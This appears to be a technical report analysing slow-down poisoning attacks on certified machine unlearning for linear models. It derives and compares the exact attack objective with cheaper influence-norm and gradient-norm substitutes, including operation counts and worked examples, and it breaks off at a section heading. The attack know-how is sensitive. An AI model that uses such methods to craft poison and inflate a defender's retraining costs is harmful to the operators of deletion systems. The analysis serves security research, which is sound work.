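# Cheaper substitutes for the exact objective in attacks on certified machine unlearning

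## Certified deletion and the attack that makes it expensive

Machine unlearning means removing the effect of chosen training data from a trained model without retraining the whole model. A model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, depend on every example in the training set, so deleting a person's record from a database does not remove its effect on them. Retraining from scratch on the remaining data does, but it requires the full computation of training again. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term in 2015, and many methods have followed. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) divides them into exact methods, which still retrain but limit how much data each retraining involves, and approximate methods, which shift the existing parameters towards the ones that retraining would have produced.

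Some approximate unlearning methods offer certified removal, which is a proof that the resulting model is statistically almost indistinguishable from a retrained one. One such scheme, published in 2020, keeps a running upper bound on its accumulated error and retrains from scratch only when that bound gets too high. In a slow-down attack, a user plants suitable training data and then asks for its deletion, which pushes the bound up and can force retraining more often. Choosing this data also takes computation, sometimes a lot. Attackers can reduce the computation by maximising a simpler function, called a surrogate objective, instead of the exact quantity that triggers retraining, though the attack may then be weaker.

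### Why anyone needs fast deletion

Much of the demand for unlearning comes from privacy law. Under the right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’) in Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, people can require an organisation to erase their personal data "without undue delay". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, lists six grounds for a request in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), including withdrawn consent and unlawful processing. It also lists five exceptions, such as legal claims and certain kinds of research.

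It is less clear when the duty extends to a model trained on the data. The EDPB (2024) wrote in an opinion on AI models that when a developer has processed personal data unlawfully, an authority may order it to erase part of the dataset or, where that is not possible, the whole dataset or the model itself. The EDPB also mentioned retraining as a possible remedy, and unlearning techniques as something developers could assess when people complain that a model reproduces their data. The law may change. In October 2026, EU member states agreed on a position for amending the GDPR (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), although that position keeps the existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

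The EDPB found that many organisations receive few erasure requests. Of the 764 that answered a 2025 survey by 32 authorities, most had received none in the previous two years, and about 70% received fewer than ten a year. More than half of the respondents were public bodies, so the sample is weak evidence about large online platforms. An organisation with nine requests a year and a model that trains in a minute can simply retrain. Unlearning is useful when requests are many or training is expensive, and an attack that slows it would do harm in those same cases.

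### Gradient, Hessian and a single Newton step

The 2020 scheme works on linear models, and the standard example is regularised logistic regression. This is a classifier that gives each feature of an input (the brightness of each pixel, say) a weight, adds up the weighted features and turns the sum into a probability for one of two labels. Write w for the vector of weights, x for an example's features and y for its label, +1 or −1. Training looks for the w that minimises

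L(w) = Σ ℓ(w·x, y) + (λn/2)‖w‖²

where the sum runs over the n training examples. The loss ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The second term is the regulariser, a penalty on large weights whose strength is λ. Besides restraining the weights, it gives the objective the shape of a bowl with exactly one lowest point, w*.

The gradient of the objective is the vector of its slopes, one for each weight, and it is zero at w*. Each example contributes a term to the gradient. In logistic regression, this term lies along the example's feature vector, and its size is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. An example that the model already classifies correctly with confidence therefore contributes very little to the gradient.

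The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. It describes the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Where the loss curves more sharply, a shorter move produces the same change in the gradient.

Now delete one example. Before the deletion all the pieces of the gradient cancelled at w*. If the deleted example's piece, including its share of the penalty, was Δ, then the remaining pieces add up to −Δ at the old weights, and the minimum has moved somewhere else. Newton's method finds it approximately by pretending that the curvature is the same everywhere. The gradient then changes in a straight line as the weights move, and a step of H⁻¹Δ, with H the Hessian on the remaining data, brings it back to zero:

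w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

Statisticians call H⁻¹Δ the influence function of the deleted example, an estimate of how much the parameters would change if the model had been trained without that example.

For least-squares regression, the curvature is constant, so one Newton step lands exactly on the new minimum and the deletion is perfect. For logistic regression, the curvature varies with the weights, so the step misses slightly. The gradient residual, which is the gradient of the remaining-data objective at the updated weights, measures this error and is zero only if the update was perfect.

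### Certified removal

*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple case in which even a small error in the parameters after deletion can reveal that an example was in the training data. In a linear regression where every training example has a feature that no other example has, a penalty on large weights makes the weight on that feature zero if the example was absent from training and non-zero if it was present. A fast deletion that leaves the weight tiny but non-zero therefore still leaves proof that the example was there. The definition of deletion therefore has to concern what an observer could infer, not only how close the parameters are.

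Guo and colleagues borrow their definition from differential privacy, a standard framework for limiting what a computation reveals about any one record. Training and deletion both involve randomness, so each produces a distribution over models. A deletion method performs (ε, δ)-certified removal if, for every set T of possible models,

P(unlearned model in T) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model in T) + δ

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, a common setting in this literature, no outcome can be more than about 2.7 times as likely under one procedure as under the other, apart from a slack of one in ten thousand.

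The randomness comes from a term added to the training objective. The whole procedure runs as follows.

1. Before training, the defender draws a random vector b, with each entry from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and minimises L(w) + b·w. A running total β starts at zero.
2. When a deletion request arrives, the defender computes the Newton step for the data in question.
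3. The defender computes an upper limit on the length of the gradient residual that this step would leave, and adds it to β. This computable limit is the gradient residual bound.
4. If β is still within the retraining threshold, the defender applies the step, which is fast.
5. If β has passed the threshold, the defender retrains from scratch on the remaining data with fresh noise, and β returns to zero.

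Noise in the training objective can hide an error made at deletion. If the update leaves a gradient residual u, the updated weights exactly minimize the remaining-data objective with noise b − u instead of b. An observer who sees only the weights therefore cannot tell an approximate deletion with noise b from a full retraining that happened to draw b − u. If u is short compared with σ, the two draws are almost equally likely.

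That reasoning also fixes the threshold. Guo and colleagues prove that normal noise with standard deviation σ masks any residual of length up to

σε / √(2 log(1.5/δ))

where the logarithm is natural. For σ = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the values that the main attack experiments later used, 1.5/δ is 15,000 and its logarithm is 9.62. Doubling that and taking the root gives 4.39, so the retraining threshold is 10/4.39, or about 2.28. The threshold is proportional to σ and ε, so with σ = 1 it falls to 0.228. It hardly responds to δ: a guarantee a hundred times stricter on that parameter, δ = 0.000001, lowers it only to about 1.88. A defender who wants more room before retraining will therefore look to σ, or to a larger λ, which shrinks the residuals themselves. Pushed far enough, both cost accuracy.

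The errors of successive deletions add up, in the worst case linearly, so the defender needs a running total. The defender totals the bound rather than the residual, and Guo and colleagues report a large gap between the two on real data. Retraining can therefore start while the true error is still far below the level that the noise could mask. An attacker only has to raise the bound to force retraining, whether or not the deletions are inaccurate.

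When no one is attacking the system, removing an example is much faster than retraining. On the task of telling 3s from 8s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, removal took 0.04 seconds and training took 15.6 seconds, a factor of 390. For classifiers of scene photographs, built on features from a network pretrained on public data, removal took 0.48 seconds and training took 124 seconds. The scene system could handle more than 10,000 deletions before it needed retraining, but making this possible reduced its accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. In such systems, the guarantee covers only the linear layer. It does not cover models with non-convex objectives, such as deep networks trained end to end.

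### A running time that the data decide

The MNIST timings show how much step 5 affects the average time per request. If a fraction f of requests triggers retraining, the average request takes about 0.04 + 15.6f seconds. That is 0.056 seconds if one request in a thousand triggers retraining, and 1.6 seconds if one in ten does. If every request triggers it, the defender spends slightly longer than it would by simply retraining every time, because it also computes and discards a Newton step for each request.

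The fraction f depends on which examples people delete. Guo and colleagues had already seen this when they sorted the MNIST training digits by the length of the Newton step needed to remove them. Oddly shaped 3s and 8s needed the longest steps, and typical ones needed the shortest. They took this to mean that outliers are harder to remove because a model tends to memorise them.

In principle, the defender could avoid this dependence on user data by applying the same error bound to every deletion. Guo and colleagues also proved a bound that holds for any data, and a defender who used it would retrain on a schedule that no user could influence. But that worst-case bound was several orders of magnitude higher than the one computed from the actual data, so the scheme would support correspondingly fewer fast deletions. The data-dependent bound makes certified removal practical, but it also makes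 the running time depend on data that users supply.

*Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) presents an attack that makes deletion require more computation. Earlier work on unlearning had assumed that users submit their data and perhaps request its deletion, but never try to harm the system. The guarantee doesn't limit computation, and in the worst case every deletion ends in full retraining. A user who can choose the data can therefore influence, within limits, how much computation the defender needs to delete it. Most data poisoning, the general name for attacks through training data, aims to reduce a model's accuracy or plant hidden misbehaviour. This attack increases the defender's computation and leaves the model's predictions alone, much as a denial-of-service attack ties up a server without breaking into it.

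Marchant and colleagues measure an attack's success in two ways. The retrain interval is the number of deletion requests that the defender handles by fast updates before the first retraining, so an interval of zero means that the first poisoned request triggers it. The retrain frequency is the share of requests that trigger retraining over a long run, which they set at 500 requests, all for poisoned examples. A stronger attack gives a shorter interval and a higher frequency. An interval of nine means that the tenth request triggers retraining, which would give a frequency of 10% if every cycle were the same length. Cycle lengths can vary, however, because the model changes as poisoned examples leave the training set.

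### What the attacker can do and know

The attacker in *Hard to Forget* controls one or more user accounts, possibly fake, and uses them to contribute training examples and later request their deletion. The defender does not know that slow-down attacks exist, but does check that data are valid (for instance, that pixel values are within range) and occasionally has someone look through the data.

To get past such checks, the attacker makes small changes to the features of genuine examples, keeping them within a fixed distance of the originals, and leaves the labels unchanged. In most of the experiments on digit images, the total change in brightness, summed over all pixels, could be at most one twentieth of the number of pixels. For an image of 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, that limit is 39.2, equivalent to turning about 39 pixels from black to white. Poisoned examples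 always made up less than 1% of the training set.

Marchant and colleagues consider two levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker sees everything except the noise vector b, including the other users' training data, the type of model and the model's current state. They concede that this assumption may be too pessimistic and use it as a worst case. A grey-box attacker knows only the type of model and works with substitute data from the same or a similar distribution. The poison replaces existing training examples in the white-box experiments and is added to them in the grey-box experiments.

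### The two-level problem

Write D_cln for the clean data and D_psn for the poisoned examples, and let C(w, D_psn) be the attacker's measure of what it costs to delete the poison from a model with weights w. The attacker wants to

maximise C(ŵ, D_psn) over the allowed choices of D_psn,

where ŵ is the result of training on D_cln and D_psn together.

This is a bilevel optimisation problem, because one optimisation sits inside another. The attacker searches for good poison in the outer level, and the defender trains the model by minimising L in the inner level. The two are hard to separate because the poison has to be in the training set before the defender trains, so the attacker has to compute the resulting model and cannot measure it. Each candidate poison changes that model, along with the gradients and Hessian that affect how much computation deletion takes. Poison that would take a great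 deal of computation to remove from the current model may take less to remove from the model trained on it.

The noise also complicates the attack, because even a white-box attacker does not know b. Since the noise is zero on average, Marchant and colleagues leave it out and use the model that noise-free training would give as an approximation.

No method solves the resulting problem exactly in general. Marchant and colleagues instead look for a local optimum using projected gradient descent. This method repeatedly shifts the poisoned features in the direction that raises C fastest and, whenever a shift breaks the limits on allowed changes, moves the features back to the nearest permitted point. Ten rounds were enough in their experiments, but each round takes a lot of computation. The attacker needs the model trained on the current poison, then has to compute how fast C changes with the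 poisoned features, including their indirect effect through training. The implicit function theorem from calculus gives the indirect part without rerunning training, but it requires solving a system of equations in the Hessian. To choose how far to move, the attacker tries one or more step lengths, and each trial requires training another model because the poison is different.

The attacker also has to choose C. Since retraining starts when β passes the threshold, the exact objective is the gradient residual bound, which is the amount that deleting the poison would add to β. Computing it involves the features of every remaining training example, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the defender's data, and the attacker has to repeat it for each candidate.

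The damage from all this effort is limited because each poisoned example can be deleted only once and so triggers at most one retraining. An attacker who trained thirty models to make the defender train five extra ones would have done more computation than the attack caused. Marchant and colleagues therefore try to reduce the computation in both parts of the problem. They try replacing the exact objective with the influence norm, which is the length of the Newton step for the poisoned data, or with the gradient norm, which also drops the Hessian. For the inner level, they try a fixed-model shortcut, which trains once on the clean data and treats that model as if the poison did not affect it.

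## The exact attack objective and its cheaper substitutes

The exact objective, the influence norm and the gradient norm come from successively looser upper bounds on the norm of the gradient residual, all in a single chain of inequalities.

Each of the n training examples has d features, and m of the examples are poisoned. As before, Δ is the deleted data's contribution to the gradient at the trained weights w*, and H is the Hessian on the remaining data. The Newton step is v = H⁻¹Δ. X is the matrix of remaining data, with one row for each of the n − m examples.

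### From the residual to a computable bound

The gradient on the remaining data is −Δ at w*. Taylor's theorem, which expresses the change in a function through its derivatives, gives the gradient after the step:

gradient residual = −Δ + H′v

Here H′ is the Hessian on the remaining data somewhere between the old and new weights. Since v = H⁻¹Δ, the vector Δ equals Hv, and so

gradient residual = (H′ − H)v

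The residual is therefore the change in curvature along the step, multiplied by the step, so it is zero for least-squares regression, where the curvature is constant. The noise term b·w does not affect the residual, because it adds a constant to the gradient and nothing to the Hessian.

For a linear model, the Hessian on the remaining data is XᵀDX + λ(n−m)I. D is a diagonal matrix that holds, for each remaining example, the second derivative ℓ″ of the loss with respect to the example's score w·x. The penalty's part, λ(n−m)I, is the same at both sets of weights and cancels, which leaves

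gradient residual = Xᵀ(D′ − D)Xv

Guo and colleagues bound this product factor by factor. The norm of a matrix, ‖X‖, is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. For a diagonal matrix, that is simply its largest entry. Each entry of D′ − D is the change in ℓ″ for one example as its score moves. If every feature vector has length at most 1, no score moves by more than ‖v‖, and if ℓ″ never changes faster than a rate γ, no entry exceeds γ‖v‖. Hence

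length of the residual ≤ γ ‖X‖ ‖v‖ ‖Xv‖

The defender adds this data-dependent bound to β. Marchant and colleagues use it as the exact objective after dropping the constant factor γ, which doesn't affect which poison is best. They divide each input by its norm so that the condition on feature vectors holds.

The bound is looser than it needs to be. Guo and colleagues set γ to 1/4 for logistic regression, but the smallest valid value is 1/(6√3), or about 0.096. Their proof also evaluates H′ at one point between the old and new weights. Such a point need not exist for a vector-valued function, so strictly H′ should be the average of the Hessian along the step. This correction halves the bound, because the average change in curvature along the step is at most half the limit on the change at its end. Together the two refinements would divide every addition to β by about 5.2. A defender could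 then handle roughly five times as many fast deletions under the same guarantee, with or without an attack.

### The influence norm

The squares of all the entries in X add up to at most n − m, because each row has length at most 1. This means that ‖X‖ is at most √(n−m), and ‖Xv‖ is at most √(n−m) ‖v‖. Substituting both gives

γ ‖X‖ ‖v‖ ‖Xv‖ ≤ γ(n−m) ‖v‖²

The multiplier γ(n−m) is the same for every candidate poison, and squaring the influence norm ‖v‖ does not change which candidate maximises it. The attacker can therefore maximise ‖v‖.

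Marchant and colleagues describe this objective as based on a "data-independent" bound, which is confusing because only part of it ignores the data's content. The multiplier γ(n−m) depends only on the loss function and the number of examples, but the influence norm depends on the data through both the gradient Δ and the Hessian. The attacker relies on this dependence to maximise the objective.

The worst-case bound of Guo and colleagues is the only one that does not depend on the data. If every example's loss gradient has norm at most C, the weights have norm at most C/λ, so Δ has norm at most 2C for a single deletion. The bound is then 4γC²/(λ²(n−1)). For logistic regression with their constants (C = 1 and γ = 1/4), λ = 0.001 and the roughly 12,000 training images of 3s and 8s in MNIST, the bound is about 83. The retraining threshold in the main attack experiments was 2.28, so a defender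 using this bound with those settings would retrain at every deletion, whether or not the data was poisoned.

### The gradient norm

The influence norm still requires the attacker to solve a system of equations in the Hessian. To avoid that, Marchant and colleagues use the fact that ‖H⁻¹Δ‖ is at most ‖H⁻¹‖ ‖Δ‖. The penalty on large weights contributes at least λ per example to the curvature in every direction. With n examples the curvature is therefore at least λn, and its inverse is at most 1/(λn):

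‖v‖ ≤ ‖Δ‖ / (λn)

The multiplier is again the same for every candidate, so only the gradient norm ‖Δ‖ remains. *Hard to Forget* prints the inequality with the Hessian in place of its inverse. That version is false, since the norm of the Hessian is at least λn, not at most 1/(λn). The inverse is clearly intended, because it appears in the paper's definition of the influence function, and the resulting objective is the same. The paper also uses |D| − 1 where this report uses n, a negligible difference in a training set of thousands.

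Under the default settings, one deletion can pass the threshold of 2.28 by itself only if its influence norm is at least 0.028 and its gradient norm is at least 0.33. An example with a gradient norm above 0.33 may still add almost nothing to β, because every inequality in the chain has slack.

The gradient on the deleted data also appears in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (Doikov and Koloskova, 2026), which studies a method that takes several regularised Newton steps and then adds noise. With an ordinary squared penalty, the paper's limit on the number of steps grows mainly with the square root of the gradient's length on the data to be forgotten, multiplied by the fraction of data removed and divided by the penalty strength. For the Newton method, this length gives more weight to gradient components in directions where the retained data vary little. The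 weighting keeps some of the Hessian information that is in the influence norm but not in the plain gradient norm.

### Two versions of the Hessian

The derivation above uses the Hessian on the remaining data, as Guo and colleagues do. Marchant and colleagues define the update with the Hessian on all the data, including the poison. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), Koh, Ang and colleagues call the estimate with the all-data Hessian "influence" and the estimate with the remaining-data Hessian a one-step Newton approximation.

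The proof requires the Newton version. If the defender used the all-data Hessian, Δ would equal Hv plus the deleted data's Hessian times v. This extra term would stay in the residual, and the data-dependent bound does not cover it.

For one unit-length example in logistic regression, the Newton step is at most about 1 + 1/(4λn) times as long as the influence estimate, which makes it up to 2% longer at the default settings. Deleting twenty identical poisoned examples together could raise the difference to about 42%. With λ at 0.00001, the weakest penalty that Marchant and colleagues tried, a single example could make the Newton step three times as long as the influence estimate.

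The choice of Hessian also affects computation. Koh and colleagues ask what would happen if various groups of examples were removed from a fixed dataset. The all-data Hessian is the same for every group, so it needs to be inverted only once, whereas the Newton version needs a new inverse for each group. For an attacker, the Newton version needs only one inversion if the model's weights stay fixed, because the remaining data are the clean data, which don't change during crafting. The all-data Hessian changes with every candidate poison, but the attacker doesn't have to invert it from scratch each time. As *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) notes, a standard formula updates the inverse quickly when each example makes only a low-rank contribution to the Hessian.

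### Holding the model fixed

The attacker can also save computation in the inner problem. Write Z for the poisoned features and ŵ(Z) for the weights that result from training on them together with the clean data. The attacker wants the slope of C(ŵ(Z), Z), where C is any of the three objectives. Z appears twice in that expression, so the chain rule gives two terms:

dC/dZ = ∂C/∂Z + (∂C/∂w)(dŵ/dZ)

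The direct term, ∂C/∂Z, describes how the objective changes when the poison changes but the trained weights stay fixed. The indirect term describes how the poison changes the objective by changing the trained weights.

Under the fixed-model shortcut, the weights come from the clean data alone, so dŵ/dZ is zero and the indirect term disappears. The direct term also changes, because the attacker computes it at the clean model's weights. An attacker could instead drop only the indirect term and retrain for each candidate, but that would keep most of the computation the shortcut is meant to avoid.

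Dropping the indirect term is not always possible. *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud, 2019) discusses the same two terms for hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as λ. A hyperparameter often affects the error on held-out data only by changing the trained weights. The direct term is then exactly zero, and an optimiser that used only that term would never change the hyperparameter. An attacker trying to lower a model's accuracy on other people's examples has the same problem. In a slow-down attack, the poison appears explicitly in Δ, so the direct term is generally not zero and the attacker can still use it.

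At the clean model, however, the gradient on the remaining data is already zero. The model was not trained on the poison, so there is nothing to delete. The vector v therefore estimates how far the weights would move if the poison were added to the training set, not the step the defender would take. Adding the poison and later deleting it move the weights by about the same distance in opposite directions, so v is still a reasonable guide to the size of the defender's step as long as that distance is short. Marchant and colleagues call the assumption behind the shortcut "dubious", since the poison must change the model at least a little, but they expect the error to be small because the poison makes up so little of the training set.

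### The indirect term without unrolling

If the attacker keeps the indirect term, the hard part is computing dŵ/dZ, because training reaches the weights through many small updates and no formula gives them as a function of the data. *Unrolling* differentiates through each update in turn. The attacker can instead use the implicit function theorem, which needs only the final weights.

It starts from the fact that the gradient of the training objective is zero at ŵ. If the poison changes slightly, the weights must move so that the gradient stays at zero. The change in the gradient due to the poison and the change due to the weights therefore cancel:

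M dZ + H dŵ = 0, so dŵ/dZ = −H⁻¹M

M contains the mixed second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes when the poisoned features change while the weights stay fixed. Here, H is the Hessian on all the data, since the model was trained on all of it.

With 20 poisoned images of 784 pixels each, dŵ/dZ has about 12 million entries, but the attacker never has to form this matrix. To get the indirect term, (∂C/∂w)(−H⁻¹M), the attacker can solve one system, Ha = ∂C/∂w, for a vector a of 784 numbers and then compute −aᵀM. One Hessian solve therefore gives the slope for all 15,680 poisoned pixels.

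In Lorraine and colleagues' comparison of memory use, unrolling stores the weights from every training step, while the implicit method stores only the final ones. The difference matters a great deal for neural networks but very little for a model with 784 weights, even if training takes the maximum of 1,000 steps that Marchant and colleagues allowed. *The Curse of Unrolling* (2022) analyses unrolling on quadratic objectives and finds that the error in the derivative grows at first when the training method is tuned for fast eventual convergence. The implicit formula can also be inaccurate, because it assumes that training has fully converged.

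Lorraine and colleagues also mention methods that replace H⁻¹ in this formula with the identity matrix, which is equivalent to unrolling one training step. Making the same replacement in the influence norm gives the gradient norm. The influence norm measures the length of a Newton step, while the gradient norm measures the length of an ordinary gradient step, up to a constant.

### What one evaluation requires

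Operation counts show how the objectives scale. Forming the Hessian takes on the order of nd² operations, solving a system in it takes d³, and multiplying X by a vector takes nd. Each of the T training steps also takes nd. The table uses the all-data Hessian, as Marchant and colleagues define it, and assumes that when the model is fixed, the attacker forms the clean data's part of the Hessian only once.

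| Objective | Model | Pass over remaining data | Hessian solve | Retraining | Order of work per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact bound | Retrained | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tnd + nd² + d³ |
| Exact bound | Fixed | Yes, for Xv | Yes | No | nd + md² + d³ |
| Influence norm | Retrained | Yes, for training and the Hessian | Yes | Yes | Tnd + nd² + d³ |
| Influence norm | Fixed | No | Yes | No | md² + d³ |
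| Gradient norm | Retrained | Yes, for training | Only for the slope | Yes | Tnd + md; the slope adds nd² + d³ |
| Gradient norm | Fixed | No | No | No | md |

Unless the attacker holds the model fixed, the substitutes save less computation than their formulas suggest. The formula for the influence norm omits X, but its Hessian changes each time the model is retrained, and recomputing it requires the remaining data. Computing the slope of the gradient norm also requires a Hessian solve, because of the indirect term. Marchant and colleagues say that the gradient norm avoids the Hessian "given" the trained weights, but an attack meets that condition throughout only if it holds the model fixed. In that case, the gradient norm takes about 16,000 operations for 20 poisoned digits, and the influence norm takes about 500 million.

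Marchant and colleagues motivate the influence norm by noting that X grows with the defender's data. By these counts, though, computing Xv adds only about 9 million operations for the 3s and 8s, or 2% of the total for the exact bound with a fixed model. It would take more operations than the Hessian solve only if n exceeded d², or about 615,000 examples. The other factor, ‖X‖, does not depend on the poison, so it can be computed once for the whole attack. Recomputing it by a full matrix decomposition for every candidate would add another nd² operations each time, or about 7 billion.

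Guo and colleagues show how a defender can make the computation time at deletion independent of n, by preparing a summary of X in advance and updating it after each deletion. The attacker can compute ‖Xv‖ in a similar way, because it depends on X only through the d-by-d matrix XᵀX. So the exact bound does not inherently take much more computation than the influence norm, and much of any difference in running time will depend on the implementation.

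### Approximations inside the exact objective

The exact objective is exact only in that it uses the defender's own formula. It measures how much β rises, whereas retraining depends on whether β exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 2.28 and each poisoned example adds 1.2, the second deletion triggers retraining. Raising each example's contribution to 2.2 improves the objective by 83%, but retraining still happens at the second deletion. The excess above the threshold doesn't count toward the next retraining either, because β returns to zero after retraining.

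The objective also assumes that the defender deletes all the poison in one call, but in the experiments the requests arrived one at a time. Guo and colleagues proved that the worst-case error grows with the square of the number of examples deleted in a single batch, but only in proportion to that number when the examples are deleted separately. This is because a batch deletion adds the steps together before their length is measured and squared. If 20 poisoned examples would all shift the weights by the same step, the squared length for the batch is 400 times that for one example, while the squared lengths for 20 separate deletions add up to only 20 times as much. If two examples would shift the weights in opposite directions, the batch objective is close to zero, although deleting them separately would raise β twice. An attacker using this objective therefore tends to favour poison that pushes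 the model in a common direction, which separate deletions do not require. The influence norm and the gradient norm share this bias, since both measure the length of a sum. Marchant and colleagues acknowledge the single-call assumption and report that the attack works anyway.

Finally, the objective leaves out the unknown noise vector b. This would give the average model exactly if the weights responded linearly to the noise, as they do in least squares, but in logistic regression the response is only approximately linear. Even with the exact average model, the computation needed for a deletion would differ from the average computation across noise draws. The noise is not small, either. With σ = 10 and 784 features, b typically has a length of about 280. In a direction where the data add almost no curvature, only the penalty limits how far the weights move, and the noise shifts them by about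 σ/(λn), or 0.83. For an image lying entirely along such a direction, this shift would change a predicted probability of 50% to about 70%.

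## What each substitute loses

The attacker needs to find the poison that makes the gradient residual bound largest, but doesn't need the bound's value. A substitute that always equals the exact objective multiplied by the same positive number therefore leads to the same poison, even if that number is a thousand, because it ranks the candidates in the same order. The attack gets weaker only if the substitute changes the order of the candidates near the top.

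Marchant and colleagues expected the influence norm to produce less effective attacks because it comes from a looser bound, but looseness alone is not a good reason to expect this. A bound that is 100 times too high for every candidate still ranks them correctly, whereas one that is twice too high for some candidates and exact for others can lead the attack to choose the wrong one. What matters is therefore how much the looseness varies between candidates. The derivation of this variation below is new; it starts from the published formulas but appears in neither paper.

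Multiplying the objective by a constant does not affect the attack's search procedure. In each round, the procedure rescales the gradient for every poisoned image to length 1 before taking a step, so the constant does not change the direction. The rule that accepts or rejects a step length compares two quantities that are both proportional to the objective, so the constant cancels there too. Squaring the objective also preserves the direction, but it can change which step lengths the rule accepts.

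### Loose bounds that keep an order

Work on graphs shows that a bound can be useless as a measurement of the gradient residual and still be informative about order. In *Certified Graph Unlearning* (2022), Chien and colleagues extend certified removal to linear models of networks, such as papers linked by citations. These models average each node's features over its neighbours, so deleting a node with many neighbours changes the features of many others. The worst-case bound for deleting a node grows roughly with the square of its number of neighbours and contains a factor of 1/λ⁴, which was 10¹⁶ at the setting they tested. When they deleted each training node in turn, the true residual also grew with the number of neighbours. The formula for the tighter, data-dependent bound doesn't show this dependence. A correct trend is still weaker evidence than a correct ranking of individual nodes.

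Yi and Wei (2024), in *Scalable and Certifiable Graph Unlearning*, used a worst-case bound this way. In their tests on large graphs, removing random links barely changed the model's accuracy. To make the test harder, they removed links between nodes with few neighbours, because their worst-case bound for deleting a link is higher there. On a small citation network, they also confirmed that their worst-case bounds were looser than the data-dependent ones.

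Influence estimates for groups of training examples show a similar pattern. Koh and colleagues compared the estimated effects of removing groups with the actual effects of retraining without them. The estimates often had large errors but ranked the groups almost correctly, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99 (1 would be a perfect match). Koh and colleagues also constructed cases in which the estimates ranked groups poorly, so the formula doesn't guarantee a good ranking for all data. Their comparison covers a model's predictions and losses, so it doesn't show how well the influence norm ranks poison by its contribution to β.

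### The influence norm leaves out the other users' data

The exact objective is ‖X‖ ‖v‖ ‖Xv‖, where v is the step that deletes the poison and X is the remaining data. X contains only clean examples, so ‖X‖ is the same for every candidate and the exact objective ranks candidates by ‖v‖ ‖Xv‖. Write r for the ratio ‖Xv‖/‖v‖. Then

exact score = ‖v‖ ‖Xv‖ = r ‖v‖²

The influence norm ranks candidates by ‖v‖, which gives the same order as ‖v‖². Its ranking can therefore differ from the exact objective's only when r varies between candidates.

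Xv lists how much each clean example's score changes when the weights move by v, so the ratio r measures how much these scores change overall per unit length of v. It lies between the smallest and largest singular values of X, which are the factors by which X stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. A direction's singular value is large if many clean examples have large components along it, and zero if none has any.

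Suppose v₁ is the available step with the largest influence norm, but another step, v₂, has the highest exact score. Since v₁ is at least as long as v₂, an attacker who takes v₁ gets at least r₁/r₂ of the highest score. This guarantee is useful when the ratios r₁ and r₂ are similar, but worthless if r₁ could be zero.

The gradient residual and its bound can both be zero in principle. This would happen if deleting the poison changed only the weight on a pixel at the edge of the image that is black in every clean digit. No clean example's score would move, so the curvature on the remaining data would stay the same. The influence norm could still be large, because only the penalty on large weights would limit how far that weight moves. In practice, a poisoned image also contains most of a genuine digit, so deleting it will usually change other weights too.

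### Three directions with the same gradient

A small example shows how the three objectives can disagree. Consider a gradient of length 1 along a direction in which X has singular value s. If the second derivative of the loss has the same value c for every clean example, the curvature in that direction is

c s² + a

where c s² comes from the data and a = λn comes from the penalty. With 10,000 examples and the default λ of 0.001, a is 10. Take c = 0.1, which is the value for an example that the model classifies with about 89% confidence. The Newton step divides the gradient by the curvature, so its length is 1/(c s² + a), and X then stretches it by s. The exact score is therefore s/(c s² + a)².

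| s² | Curvature | Gradient norm | Influence norm | Exact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 1 | 0.099 | 0.0098 |
| 33.3 | 13.3 | 1 | 0.075 | 0.0325 |
| 3,000 | 310 | 1 | 0.003 | 0.0006 |

The gradient norm can't tell the three directions apart. The influence norm correctly puts the third direction last, but it prefers the first to the second, although the second has an exact score 3.3 times as high. An attacker who followed the influence norm here would get 30% of the best available score. (The guarantee above promises only 17%.)

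The influence norm is wrong about the first two because it rewards long steps regardless of whether any clean data lie in their direction. With s² = 1, there is little data to hold the weights in place, so they move a long way, but few scores change as a result. With s² = 3,000, any movement would change many scores, but the data hold the weights almost still. The exact score is highest in between. Setting its derivative with respect to s to zero gives c s² + a = 4c s², so the peak is at

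s² = a/(3c)

which is 33.3 in the example. At the peak, the data contribute a third as much curvature as the penalty does. For images of 784 pixels scaled to length 1, the average value of s² would be about 13 with 10,000 examples, so the peak is well within the plausible range.

The table also shows why a bound's overall looseness is a poor guide to the harm it does. If 3,000 is the largest value of s² in the data, the bound behind the influence norm is too high by a factor of about 183 in the first direction, 32 in the second and 3 in the third. The difference between 183 and 32 is large enough to reverse the order of the first two directions, whereas a factor of 183 in all three would have left the order unchanged.

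Real gradients are less extreme because they spread over many directions. If a gradient of length 1 is split equally between the first two directions, its influence norm is 0.088 and its exact score is 0.0276, which is 85% of the score for the second direction alone. The influence norm loses a lot only when almost all of the gradient lies in directions where the clean data are sparse. The example also assumes the same c everywhere. In a real model, c differs between data points, and the directions in the Hessian don't line up exactly with those in X.

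The influence norm's preference for sparse directions is less of a drawback when the poison is deleted one example at a time, as in the experiments. Suppose the attacker brightens the same patch of normally black pixels in 20 images, and the patch then accounts for a third of each image's squared length. The exact objective leaves out the poison when it computes Xv, so a step along this patch scores zero. But when the defender deletes the first image, the other 19 are still in the data and raise s² along the patch from zero to about 6.3. A gradient of length 1 in that direction would then score about 0.022, more than twice the score in the first row of the table. The poisoned images therefore raise the score for each other's deletion, an effect that the exact objective omits.

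### Regularisation affects the substitutes differently

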